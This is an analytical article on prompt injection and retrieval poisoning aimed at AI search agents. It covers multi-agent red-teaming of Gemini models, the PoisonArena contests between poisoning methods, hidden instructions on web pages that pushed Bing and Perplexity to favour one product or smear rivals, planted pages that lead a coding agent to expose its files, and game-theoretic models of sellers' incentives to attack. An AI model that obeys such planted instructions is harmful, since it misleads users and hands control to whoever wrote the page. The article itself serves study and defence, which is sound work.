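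Sixteen AI agents in eight teams carried out the attacks. They shared notes, could see one another's best attempts, and could together make up to 320 queries to the target model per scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, the most robust target was also Gemini 4 Argon, which resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 queries and 66% over all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%, respectively. The three Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, each resisted in only 1% over all 320 queries.

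The attacker's ability made a large difference. When weaker Gemini models ran the same attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for the first 150 queries. A target that looks secure today may therefore become less secure as attackers improve, even if the target stays the same.

The percentages don't translate directly into risks for users. Google switched off its models' usual safeguards, which made the attack easier than it would be against a finished product. The requested actions were also mostly harmless, so screening for dangerous requests wouldn't have stopped most of the attacks. That makes this a reasonable test for the camera question, where recommending A's camera also looks harmless.

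### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

An agent that reads many sources may meet several injections in one answer. If there are *n* of them, and each succeeds with probability *p* whatever happens to the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The table uses three values of *p*. The first, 3%, is the average success rate per attempt in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. The other two, 13% and 34%, are the shares of scenarios in which the swarm defeated Gemini 4 Argon within 150 and 320 queries. These two values represent attackers who practise privately on the same model and then publish what worked.

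| Injections in the input | *p* = 3% | *p* = 13% | *p* = 34% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 13% | 34% |
| 3 | 9% | 34% | 71% |
| 5 | 14% | 50% | 87% |
| 10 | 26% | 75% | 98% |

If maker A, maker B and the fake shop each plant one injection, the user's risk is about two to three times the risk estimated from a test with a single attacker. Risk also builds up over time. If an agent meets one injection per question and has a 3% chance of obeying each, it has a 95% chance of obeying at least one over 100 questions.

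Reading more pages can therefore make an agent less vulnerable to false assertions but more vulnerable to commands. Ten extra honest reviews reduce the influence of an invented laboratory result, but if the extra pages come from unknown authors, any of them could contain an instruction.

These figures are only a guide, because the attempts are unlikely to be independent. All the injections target the same model, so they may succeed or fail together. If a model follows a certain injection in 13% of tasks and never in the others, ten copies of it still succeed in 13% of tasks, not the 75% expected from independent attempts. Attackers who all use the same free tool or copy the same example from the internet would come close to this case.

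Attackers who learn from failure depart from the formula in the other direction. As a rough check, if every query had the same small chance of success, Gemini 4 Argon's 87% resistance after 150 queries would imply 0.87^(320/150), or 74%, after 320. It resisted in only 66% of scenarios. Among the scenarios still unbroken after the first 150 queries, the success rate per query was about 75% higher than it had been during them. The agents' shared notes may explain the increase, although with 100 scenarios some of it could be chance. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation predicts 10% resistance, which matches what Kurakin and colleagues observed.

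Injections in the same input can also affect one another. A crude one might make the model less likely to follow a subtle one. If three injections each had a 13% chance of success whatever the others did, the chance that at least one succeeds would be between 13% and 39%, however closely their successes were linked. But injections can also work together. Chang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that reads two planted pages. The first contains instructions to make the agent's files available on a local server and visit the second, which contains instructions to open that server to the internet. Neither page exposes the files to outsiders by itself, so testing each page alone could find no successful attack, and a filter that checks pages one at a time could pass both.

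## When attackers want different answers to the same question

Makers A and B can't both have their camera recommended, so each maker's planted pages compete with the other's as well as with the honest ones. A user might hope that the rival pages cancel out and the honest pages determine the answer. *PoisonArena* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports what are probably the most detailed experiments on this situation, with several attackers each trying to plant a different wrong answer to one question. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is the conference version of the same study.

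The study also lists publicly reported contests of this kind outside AI. For example, fake locksmiths compete for emergency calls through bogus Google Maps listings, and some traders spread bad news about a share while others talk it up.

### How the contests worked

The researchers took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 100 from MS MARCO, a similar collection from Bing. They left out yes-or-no questions because each attacker needs its own wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote eight wrong answers to each question, and people checked that these were about equally hard to plant. This matters because, as *ToxicRAG* (2026) points out, a comparison of methods with different targets partly measures how difficult the targets are. The researchers also prepared attacks for six wrong answers per question, so that a method's score did not depend on one easy target.

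In the main experiments, an embedding model called Contriever fetched five documents, and Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, answered from them. Each attacker planted five short documents per question. A lone attacker could therefore fill all five slots, so this is a harsher test than the camera example, where no one controls more than two pages in ten.

The seven poisoning methods differ mainly in how they get documents retrieved. GASLITE tunes its text to exploit embedding-based search. PoisonedRAG has a white-box version for attackers who can inspect the retriever and a black-box version for those who can't. AdvDecoding produces documents that read naturally, GARAG introduces typos, and ContentPoison makes changes meant to go unnoticed by people. CorpusPoison originally affected only retrieval, so the researchers added the false answer to its text. ContentPoison needed so much computing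 time that the researchers ran it on only 20 questions.

In one kind of contest, a fixed group of two, three or four methods attacked the same questions. The other was a long simulation in which each round paired a question with a random group of at least two methods. A method won a round if its target answer appeared in the reply, so one round could have several winners or none. On Natural Questions, this automatic scoring came within six percentage points of human judgement for every method.

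### Turning wins into strengths

A method that often wins against weak opponents isn't necessarily better than one that sometimes wins against strong opponents. To allow for this, Chen and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on much the same idea. Each method *i* has a strength θᵢ, and the chance that it beats method *j* is

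*P* = e^θᵢ / (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

The chance that one attack beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. GASLITE has a strength of 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG has 0.11, a difference of 1.58. Since e^−1.58 is about 0.21, the chance that GASLITE wins is 1/1.21, or 83%.

The simulation estimates the strengths by adjusting them after every round, so that the observed result becomes more likely. Suppose *i* has just beaten *j*. The logarithm of the probability of that result is

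log *P* = θᵢ − log(e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ).

Its derivative with respect to θᵢ is 1 − *P*, and its derivative with respect to θⱼ is −(1 − *P*). The winner's strength therefore rises by η(1 − *P*) and the loser's falls by the same amount, where η is a small number that sets the step size. Each strength moves by 0.17η if GASLITE beats white-box PoisonedRAG, as expected, and by 0.83η if GASLITE loses. In a round with several winners and losers, each winner-loser pair adds one such step.

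The paper's formula for the loser puts the winner's strength in the numerator instead of the loser's. With that formula, an expected defeat would lower white-box PoisonedRAG's strength by 0.83η, about five times the correct amount. This is probably just a misprint that didn't affect the main results. The correct rule never changes the sum of the strengths, and the seven strengths in the main table add up to zero, as they should if every method started at zero. But the strengths for the commercial models add up to between −6 and −8, so they are best left out of any comparison.

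Even the main strengths are more useful for ranking methods than for predicting results. When GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG competed directly, GASLITE succeeded in 87% of trials and PoisonedRAG in 0.05%. GASLITE therefore won nearly every trial that either method won, far more than the predicted 83%. The simulation stops once the ranking has stayed the same for a set number of rounds (50 in the paper's example), and the strengths can still be far from their final values by then.

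### Success rates alone and against rivals

The table gives the results on Natural Questions. Because each attacker planted five documents and the system fetched five, the paper's measure of retrieval equals the share of fetched documents that an attacker planted.

| Method | Success alone | Success in the simulation | Slots held alone | Slots held in the simulation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
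| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 1.69 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 12.3% | 97.8% | 17.7% | 0.11 |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 7.6% | 97.4% | 10.3% | −0.23 |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 10.6% | 98.9% | 16.0% | −0.14 |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 6.2% | 85.2% | 27.6% | −0.35 |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 0.8% | 45.0% | 0.8% | −0.53 |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 0.6% | 63.2% | 1.5% | −0.56 |

Every method did worse against rivals, and most did much worse. Only AdvDecoding and black-box PoisonedRAG swapped places in the ranking of the seven methods by strength, which is less change than the paper's emphasis on weak methods overtaking strong ones might suggest.

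The ranking changed more when the attackers did not know the exact question. In this setup, GPT-4o rewrote each question in ten ways. The attackers prepared their documents with five of the rewrites, and the researchers tested the documents on the other five. White-box PoisonedRAG was now the best method when it attacked alone, with 87%, but it fell to 7% and fourth place in the simulation. The simpler black-box version fell from 73% to 12% and came second. The setup with unknown questions is closer to maker A's position.

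GASLITE's 58% success rate in the simulation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. In the fixed contests with two, three and four attackers, it succeeded more than 80% of the time. Larger groups in the simulation don't explain the gap, because GASLITE still held 99.6% of the slots. The model therefore received almost only GASLITE's documents, as it does when GASLITE attacks alone and succeeds in 87% of trials.

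A counting error is a likelier explanation. The paper defines a method's simulated success rate as its wins divided by the rounds it took part in, but the researchers' software may have divided by all rounds. If every group size was equally likely, each method took part in 57% or 64% of rounds, depending on whether the simulation ever drew all seven methods together. Across ten combinations of model, language and settings, GASLITE's simulated rate was between 54% and 66% of its rate when attacking alone, about what this error would produce. If so, GASLITE lost almost nothing to its rivals. White-box PoisonedRAG's true average would be about 20% instead of 12%, close to its result in the contests with four attackers. The weaker methods would still have collapsed, but somewhat less than the table shows.

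### Why retrieval comes before persuasion

GASLITE wins because its rivals' documents almost never reach the model. White-box PoisonedRAG held 98% of the slots when it attacked alone but 0.05% alongside GASLITE, even though its false passages were as persuasive as before.

When two methods share the slots more evenly, the text of their documents matters a good deal. CorpusPoison held 73% of the slots against black-box PoisonedRAG but succeeded in only 25% of trials, while PoisonedRAG succeeded in 47%. Against the white-box version, CorpusPoison held 64% of the slots and succeeded in 24% of trials, compared with 58% for PoisonedRAG. CorpusPoison's documents rank well, but they attach a bare wrong answer to text that reads like gibberish. Even with no competing attack and 85% of the slots, it succeeded in only 41% of trials.

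The study's design also favours retrieval as an explanation. To make the comparison fair, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o write the supporting passages for the wrong answers, so the methods differed more in ranking than in argument. A contest between attackers with equally good rankings but very different arguments could suggest a different explanation.

GASLITE's advantage may also be narrower than it looks, because the experiments used a single retriever with no further checks. Many search systems have a second model, called a reranker, that reorders the retrieved documents and keeps the most relevant. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a study of poisoning against such systems, found that reranking can greatly weaken earlier attacks. The study also introduced a stronger attack.

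### More slots, fewer planted documents and stronger models

With ten slots instead of five, a lone attacker still planted only five documents, so at least half of the input came from elsewhere. GASLITE's solo success rate fell from 87% to 75%, and white-box PoisonedRAG's fell from 84% to 54%.

In the simulation, increasing the number of slots from five to ten helped the weaker attackers. GASLITE fell from 58% to 48%, while black-box PoisonedRAG rose from 8% to 14% and white-box PoisonedRAG from 12% to 16%. GASLITE could fill every slot when there were five, but only half of them when there were ten.

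The researchers also varied the number of documents each attacker planted, from one to five. GASLITE did better with more documents, but every other method did worse, because rivals were also planting more and the slots went to whoever ranked highest. For most attackers with many rivals, planting more documents seems to be a poor substitute for ranking higher.

Using stronger language models changed the results little. Chen and colleagues reused documents prepared for a small open-weight model against GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. White-box PoisonedRAG succeeded in 73% to 90% of trials when it was the only attack, and in 10% to 16% in the simulation with competing attackers. The researchers conclude that the effects of competition are essentially independent of a model's size or strength. This is plausible for retrieval, which finishes before the language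 model starts reading, but less certain for the answers, because all five models are now well behind the frontier and could not search beyond the handful of documents they were given. An agent that can search further when its sources seem odd might do better.

### Acting second

The advantage of reading a rival's planted documents before writing one's own was especially clear when ContentPoison competed with CorpusPoison. ContentPoison succeeded in 10% of trials when both attacked at once, in none when it went first and in 40% when it went second. It had succeeded in 36% without a rival, so seeing CorpusPoison's documents fully offset the effect of competing with them, at least on the 20 questions tested. Seeing the rival's documents didn't help much against GASLITE, which dominated in either order.

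Responding to an earlier attack can take much more computing time. White-box PoisonedRAG normally took 265 seconds per question on one graphics card, but 4,155 seconds when it had to compete with documents already planted using GASLITE. This was an extreme case, and ContentPoison took less time when it followed each of the rival attacks than when it was used alone.

On the web, the advantage that the experiment measured belongs only to whichever maker revised its pages last. If maker B studies maker A's pages and outranks them, A can study B's new pages and respond.

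### A defence with one attacker and with several

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiments with InstructRAG, a method that shows the language model worked examples of how to assess each document before answering. The table compares success rates with and without it.

| Method | Alone, no defence | Alone, with defence | Simulation, no defence | Simulation, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 90.2% | 12.3% | 7.5% |
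| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 86.8% | 7.6% | 5.1% |
| AdvDecoding | 49.0% | 56.4% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| CorpusPoison | 41.4% | 46.8% | 6.2% | 2.6% |
| ContentPoison | 36.0% | 18.0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| GARAG | 7.0% | 5.6% | 0.6% | 4.3% |

With one attacker, the defence backfired against four of these six methods. A likely reason is that a lone attacker usually held nearly all five slots. When all five documents supported the same false answer, even careful assessment revealed no disagreement between them. The defence did help against ContentPoison, whose unnatural text is easy to recognise.

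With several attackers, the documents contradict one another, so the model has something to assess. Every attack method in the table except GARAG did worse against the InstructRAG defence, and GASLITE fell from 58% to 48%. GARAG's rise may be partly due to the scoring, because the researchers filtered out wrong answers the model had made up, then credited GARAG with the remaining ones that no other attacker had targeted. InstructRAG would have looked harmful against most of these methods in a test with a single attacker, but moderately helpful in a test with several.

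### Whether rivals cancel out

Rival attackers can cancel each other out only if some honest material remains, and very little did in these experiments. When the two versions of PoisonedRAG attacked the same question, they together filled more than 99% of the slots, which left the model with little besides what it had learned in training.

Chen and colleagues don't report how often the system gave the correct answer, but their results for pairs of attackers set limits on how often it gave a planted one. The share of replies with at least one planted answer must be between the more successful attacker's rate and the sum of the two attackers' rates. It equals the sum only if no reply contains both planted answers.

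| Attackers | Success of each | Replies with a planted answer | Better attacker alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG | 87.0% and 0.05% | 87% | 87% |
| White-box and black-box PoisonedRAG | 62.3% and 29.6% | 62–92% | 84% |
| White-box PoisonedRAG and AdvDecoding | 57.1% and 29.7% | 57–87% | 84% |
| AdvDecoding and black-box PoisonedRAG | 39.3% and 34.0% | 39–73% | 74% |
| AdvDecoding and CorpusPoison | 40.1% and 23.8% | 40–64% | 49% |

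The result is clearest for GASLITE. Its rival almost never succeeded, but the user was as badly off as when GASLITE attacked alone. When AdvDecoding competed with black-box PoisonedRAG, at most 73% of replies contained a planted answer, compared with 74% for black-box PoisonedRAG alone, so the user was at least slightly better off. For the other three pairs, the ranges are too wide to tell whether the user gained or lost. Black-box PoisonedRAG's success fell from 74% alone to 30% against the white-box version, but that fall doesn't show that the system became much safer, because between 62% and 92% of its replies contained a planted answer.

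Some replies did contain both targets. When white-box PoisonedRAG competed with AdvDecoding on Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model, PoisonedRAG succeeded in 70% of trials and AdvDecoding in 52%. These rates add up to 122%, so at least 22% of the replies named both wrong answers. The camera buyer might similarly be told that the best choice is either A's camera or B's.

The simulation doesn't settle the matter, because the share of rounds that ended with a planted answer depends on the possible counting error. Under the paper's definition, its success rates imply that this share was at most 55% to 61%. If the researchers instead divided by all rounds, the limit is 96%. Neither figure includes replies in which the model refused or made a mistake of its own.

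A different scoring rule would also change these figures. *PURPOSE* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that try to resolve conflicts between sources, describes a stricter rule under which an answer is wrong only if it contains the false claim and omits the true one. The study gives two replies in which MADAM-RAG, the system of debating model copies, presented a false claim and the true one as equally credible. The attacker had wanted to create this doubt, but both replies counted as failures for the attacker under the stricter rule, whereas they would have counted as successes under Chen and colleagues' rule. A hedged reply is less harmful than a confident falsehood but worse than a correct answer, so reporting correct, mixed, wrong and missing answers separately would be more informative.

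Rival attackers might still cancel each other out when each controls only a few slots and honest pages fill many, since divided attackers are easier to outvote. The experiments provide little evidence about such cases, because each attacker could plant as many documents as the system would read.

### Other evidence on several attackers

Researchers had already noticed competition between attackers in earlier work on training data. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in the data so that a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in a photograph, later makes the model give a chosen output. Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) found in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* that each attacker's success rate fell as more attackers poisoned the same dataset. They turned this into a defence by adding artificial attackers. An operator who copied the idea in a search system would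 have to give decoys slots that honest pages could have filled.

Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, found that several backdoors could work in one image classifier with little loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, and that defences designed for a single attack didn't reliably remove them. Under existing defences, the attacks still succeeded on average 64% of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 84% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. A new defence designed for several attacks reduced these rates to 8% and 10%.

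The two studies need not contradict each other. A classifier can in principle learn a separate response to each trigger, so attackers with different triggers don't have to compete for the same output, although they may still interfere with each other during training. Similarly, if maker A targets an agent's answers about cameras and another company targets its answers about headphones, both can succeed. They become rivals only when they need the same slots or want different answers to the same question.

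The order of attacks can also matter in training data. *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024) distinguishes attackers who poison a dataset at the same time from those who do so one after another, and examines whether an early trigger survives later ones. These attackers don't overwrite one another's examples, much as web attackers can't edit one another's pages. But an early web page can lose its whole effect if it drops out of the search results.

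Studies of poisoning have begun to address competition between attackers. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), a paper on tracing a bad answer back to the planted words that caused it, notes that success rates for a single attacker can be misleading when several poisoners compete.

Experiments with competing prompt injections are harder to find, and the results for false documents may not apply to them. An agent can obey two injected commands in one run if they are compatible, for instance by recommending A's camera and linking to the fake shop. If the commands conflict, as when each tells the agent to recommend a different camera, it might follow the more forceful one or the last one it read, or it might notice the conflict and distrust both pages.

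The closest evidence comes from attackers who worked on the same targets separately. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three language models attacked three others in 21 scenarios, and each attacker could revise its text after seeing how the target responded. Attackers succeeded in 0% to 1% of contests when only the first attempt counted, and in 8% to 17% when they had 15 attempts. Together, the three attackers found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, but they also had three times as many contests, so part of the gain came from extra attempts.

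## Why rivals manipulate search answers even when all of them lose

Makers A and B can each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, but if both attack, both can end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Where it applies, manipulation can spread even though it hurts every seller, and appealing to their common interest is unlikely to stop it.

### Attacks on Bing and Perplexity in 2024

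In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) looked for this dilemma in commercial products. They tested two AI search engines, Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and two models that could call plugins (an early form of the tools described above), GPT-4 and Claude 3. These models are now several generations old.

The researchers put 50 pages about invented cameras, books and news stories on their own website. The pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find them, so in the tests the researchers asked the search engine to look on that site and make a recommendation. Some pages contained an instruction, invisible to human visitors, to recommend only the product on that page.

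The simplest test compared two similar cameras. Without an attack, Bing recommended both every time. When one camera's page contained an attack, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending it every time, so its whole advantage came from Bing recommending the other camera less often.

The attack could also make up for a product's lack of reputation. When an invented camera competed with models from established brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras. For plugins, praise alone in the description made no difference, but extreme claims did, such as accusing the developers of all rival plugins of serious crimes. In some cases an attack raised a plugin's selection rate from 0% to more than 90%.

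Nestaas and colleagues know of no clear way to push a competitor down in traditional search rankings except by removing links to it. With a language model, they could push a competitor down from an unrelated page. On one news page, they planted an instruction to cite only a particular fictional newspaper, whose own pages were elsewhere on the site. This worked on Bing in at most 25% of trials, most often when Bing read the page with the instruction last. In 80% of the successful trials, Bing's answer didn't mention that page, so a newspaper that benefited could plausibly deny involvement.

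Another test used ordinary web searches. The researchers added a note to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory and that its official website belonged to someone else. Three models read the page through Perplexity in 23 trials and repeated the claim in all of them. Claude 3 Opus cited the official website in five of its seven trials, but in four of those it warned the user against the site.

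### Four competitors

In the main test, the researchers asked Bing and Perplexity to choose among four competing products and varied how many of the four pages contained an attack. A product without an attack could increase its recommendation rate by adding one, no matter how many others already had one. But the rates fell as more products attacked, and when all four did, each was recommended less often than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, one of the models Perplexity offered, often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks. The pattern also appeared with other wordings of the question and with real products among the competitors.

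With news plugins, the outcome depended on whether the model normally chose a plugin that wasn't attacking. One plugin was described as offering balanced news from many providers, and each of the others covered a single provider such as the BBC or CNN. Claude 3 Opus normally chose the balanced plugin. A single attacker could change that choice, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the balanced plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo rarely chose the balanced plugin, so each provider still had a reason to attack, although GPT-4 selected the attackers less often overall when several competed.

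Direct attacks like these succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials on Bing. They would probably do much worse today because the strongest current models resist most injected commands. However, a planted recommendation is harder to recognise than an unrelated request, and some of the 2024 attacks contained only exaggerated claims, with no instruction for a model to refuse. Better resistance also changes the sellers' incentives, possibly in an unexpected direction.

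### A repeated game between two sellers

Makers A and B compete repeatedly, so each can punish the other for attacking. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models this as a game with many rounds, in which two sellers with equally good products share a market worth 1 per round. In each round, each seller either refrains or pays *c* to attack, and an attack succeeds with probability *p*. If only one seller succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If neither succeeds, they split it equally. If both succeed, they also split it equally, but the answers become so poor that users lose trust and the market's value falls to β, which is less than 1.

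A seller can therefore expect one of four payoffs. The table gives their values for *c* = 0.05 and β = 0.4 at two success rates.

| What happens | Payoff to the seller | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both refrain | *R* = 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| The seller attacks, the rival refrains | *T* = (1 + *p*)/2 − *c* | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| The seller refrains, the rival attacks | *S* = (1 − *p*)/2 | 0.100 | 0.220 |
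| Both attack | *Q* = 1/2 − (1 − β)*p*²/2 − *c* | 0.258 | 0.356 |

A seller does better by attacking whatever the rival does, since *T* > *R* in one column and *Q* > *S* in the other. If the sellers met only once, both would therefore attack. But *R* > *Q*, so both would do worse than if neither had attacked.

With repeated rounds, each seller can refrain on the understanding that one attack will end the truce forever. The discount factor δ measures patience. A profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, and a profit of 1 in every later round is worth δ/(1 − δ). A seller who breaks the truce gains *T* − *R* once and loses *R* − *Q* in every later round, so restraint pays if

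*T* − *R* ≤ (*R* − *Q*) δ/(1 − δ).

Rearranging and inserting the payoffs gives the lowest discount factor at which restraint holds:

δ* = (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *Q*) = (*p* − 2*c*)/(*p* + (1 − β)*p*²).

Suppose δ is 0.6, so that all later rounds together count 1.5 times as much as the present one. At *p* = 0.8, an attack gains 0.35 now and loses 1.5 × 0.242 = 0.363 later, so both sellers refrain. The search company then adds a filter that cuts the success rate by 30%, to 0.56. An attack now gains only 0.23, but the later loss has fallen further, to 1.5 × 0.144 = 0.216, so both sellers attack. The formula's threshold has risen from 0.591 to 0.615, above the sellers' discount factor of 0.6. Users who used to get unmanipulated answers now face at least one successful manipulation in 81% of rounds (1 − 0.44²).

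The filter backfires because it weakens the punishment more than the temptation. The temptation is roughly proportional to the success rate *p*, since one successful attack wins the market. The damage to the market is proportional to *p*², since it requires two successes. With these numbers, restraint fails at any success rate between about 0.38 and 0.73, and 0.56 is almost exactly the most tempting rate. A filter that starts from 0.8 has to push the rate below 0.38 to help.

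Hu also considers sellers who can choose how strong an attack to build. A defence that only caps the attack's success rate has no effect on these sellers if the cap is above the rate they would have chosen anyway.

Raising the cost of attacks is more dependable. In this example, if an attack cost 5.6% of the market instead of 5%, restraint would be worthwhile at every success rate. The risk of demotion by Google or Microsoft raises the expected cost.

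### How far the result depends on its assumptions

In this example, a partial defence can provoke attacks only if the sellers' discount factor falls within a narrow band. For these values of *c* and β, the threshold peaks at 0.616 and is 0.563 for an attack that always succeeds. Sellers with a discount factor above 0.616 would refrain at any success rate. Those below 0.563 would attack at any success rate except a low one, so weakening an attack that always succeeds could never cause them to start attacking. Sellers between the two values are very impatient or expect the market to change before the next round.

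The cost of an attack matters a great deal but is hard to estimate. From the computing bills of earlier experiments and a range of guesses about the profits at stake, Hu puts it between 0.015% and 45% of a round's market. If it is 0.015%, even patient sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 would attack at success rates between about 0.6% and 8%, because trying costs them almost nothing and retaliation that nearly always fails doesn't deter them. The average success rate in the public competition described earlier was 3%, which falls between those rates.

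The threat to retaliate forever is also doubtful, since both sellers would gain from agreeing to stop. Hu's main alternative is tit-for-tat, in which the rival attacks once in reply and then stops. The threshold becomes 1 − 2*c*/*p*, which is 0.875 at *p* = 0.8 and 0.821 at *p* = 0.56, so sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 would attack in both cases. However, this threshold always falls when *p* falls, so a partial defence can no longer backfire. The paradox came from the falling damage from joint attacks, but under tit-for-tat the two sellers never attack in the same round, so β has no effect.

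Real sellers also differ in skill. Suppose the filter catches maker A's attacks more often than B's, so that A succeeds with probability 0.56 and B still with 0.8. Hu's formula for unequal players then gives B a threshold of 0.84, up from 0.59 when both succeed with probability 0.8, because B gains as much as before from breaking the truce but loses less when A retaliates. The truce survives only if the more tempted seller, here B, is willing to keep it.

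Hu assumes that each seller sees at the end of every round whether the other attacked, and describes this as the best case for cooperation. Maker A, however, would see only that the agent had stopped recommending its camera. B could have caused this, but an AI search engine can also run quite different searches for the same question on the same day. If A retaliates after every bad result, it will soon end the truce by accident, but if it waits for proof, B can cheat for some time.

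Hu concludes that restraint becomes easier as the number of attackers grows beyond two. The formula behind this seems to be wrong, because it doesn't give the payoff *Q* in the table for two sellers. It gives each attacker a share of the market whenever any attack succeeds, even if the successful attack was someone else's. With this corrected, the first attacker among four sellers has a threshold of 0.83 at *p* = 0.8, compared with 0.59 for two. The threshold is higher because an attacker with three rivals has more to win, and the model includes damage to the market only when every attack succeeds. In the experiments by Nestaas and colleagues, results got worse before everyone had attacked, so 0.83 may be too high, but the correction points towards more manipulation in crowded markets.

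### When everyone improves their pages

Most businesses that want to appear in AI answers use generative engine optimization, such as adding figures or making a page easier to read, rather than planting commands. Martinez traces the term to an experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues, who gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for a question and rewrote one of them. Adding quotations raised that page's share of the answer, weighted toward text near the beginning, from 19.3% to 27.2%. This relative gain of 41% led to marketing claims that optimization increases visibility by "up to 40%". But the experiment supplied the page to the model and left the other four pages unchanged. The five shares always add up to 100%, so the other pages lost what the rewritten one gained.

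*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such methods much more widely, with about 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. Three of its six subject areas involved recommending products, and the other three involved answering questions. It measured how many places a page moved up in the answer's order of citations. The table compares two of the best rewriting methods with placing the unchanged page first in the input to the model, GPT-4o mini. Negative numbers mean the page moved down.

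| Change | Retail | Video games | Books | Web questions | News | Debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for language models added at the top | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Whole page rewritten to improve it | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Unchanged page placed first | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |

Rewriting pages rarely helped. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant gain, and none did with a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even for retail products, the added summary left 61% of pages where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. Some popular advice was harmful, such as adding statistics to pages on debated questions, which lowered them by 0.80 places.

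For retail products, being first in the input helped nearly eight times as much as the best rewriting method. A page's position in the input usually depends on its search ranking, so the older competition for rankings may still matter more than the page's content. But both models were small ones from 2024, and larger models may be less sensitive to position.

Puerto and colleagues then let more of the competing pages use the same method. The average gain for pages using it shrank steadily and was close to zero when all of them did. This is partly because, when an answer cites the same number of sources as before, one page can move up only if another moves down, so the average change over all pages must be zero.

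### Why one contest destroys value and the other mostly moves it around

The same arithmetic explains part of the contrast with Bing and Perplexity. A measure based on the order of citations can't show a loss for everyone. Nestaas and colleagues instead counted how often the search engine recommended each product. That number can fall for all products at once, as it did when Claude 3 refused to choose.

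The sellers' methods also differ in whether they conflict when several sellers use them. Planted commands contradict one another because each tells the model to ignore the other products, and a model that detects the contradiction may discount every page involved. Clearly written product descriptions don't conflict this way. In Hu's terms, β is well below 1 for planted commands and probably close to 1 for ordinary rewriting.

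Even when β equals 1, sellers lose a little if both optimize, because each gets 1/2 − *c*, which is half the market minus the wasted cost. This is still a prisoner's dilemma, but one so mild that the contest is nearly zero-sum. It is also harder to escape, because punishment reduces the other side's payoff so little. The threshold for restraint is 1 − 2*c*/*p*, or 0.875 at *p* = 0.8. Ordinary optimization should therefore spread more easily than outright attacks.

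Sellers' efforts can help or hurt users even when no seller gains an advantage. Buyers may learn more if every camera maker writes a clearer description, but they are worse off if every maker adds doubtful statistics.

### Rewriting in response to competitors

A seller can try to stay ahead by choosing changes its competitors haven't made. Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Vacuum*, trained a small model to do this. It reads the question and all five competing documents, then picks a combination from 15 possible changes, such as shortening the text or adding quotations. There are 32,768 combinations (2¹⁵), so the researchers used a search method to find good ones for each training example and trained the model on those.

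They tested it when 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the five documents came from competitors who had already optimized. The table gives the target page's percentage share of the answer, again with more weight for earlier text. The model gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers.

| What the target page does | No competitor optimizes | Average over all five adoption rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 18.0 |
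| Adds quotations | 22.0 | 19.6 |
| Adds statistics | 23.1 | 21.7 |
| Uses AgenticGEO, an earlier automated method | 28.0 | 25.2 |
| Chooses changes after reading competitors | 32.6 | 29.9 |

An unchanged page lost visibility because other pages had changed. Once four of the five documents came from optimizing competitors, pages with only one type of change were less visible than an unchanged page had been before anyone optimized. The new method declined most slowly, falling 11.4% as adoption rose from zero to 80%, and showed no significant loss at 20%.

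The new method's advantage still depends on adopting it before competitors do. The simulated competitors used random combinations, added quotations or ran an older automated method, and none of them read the other pages first. If all five pages used the new method equally well, each would be back at 20%.

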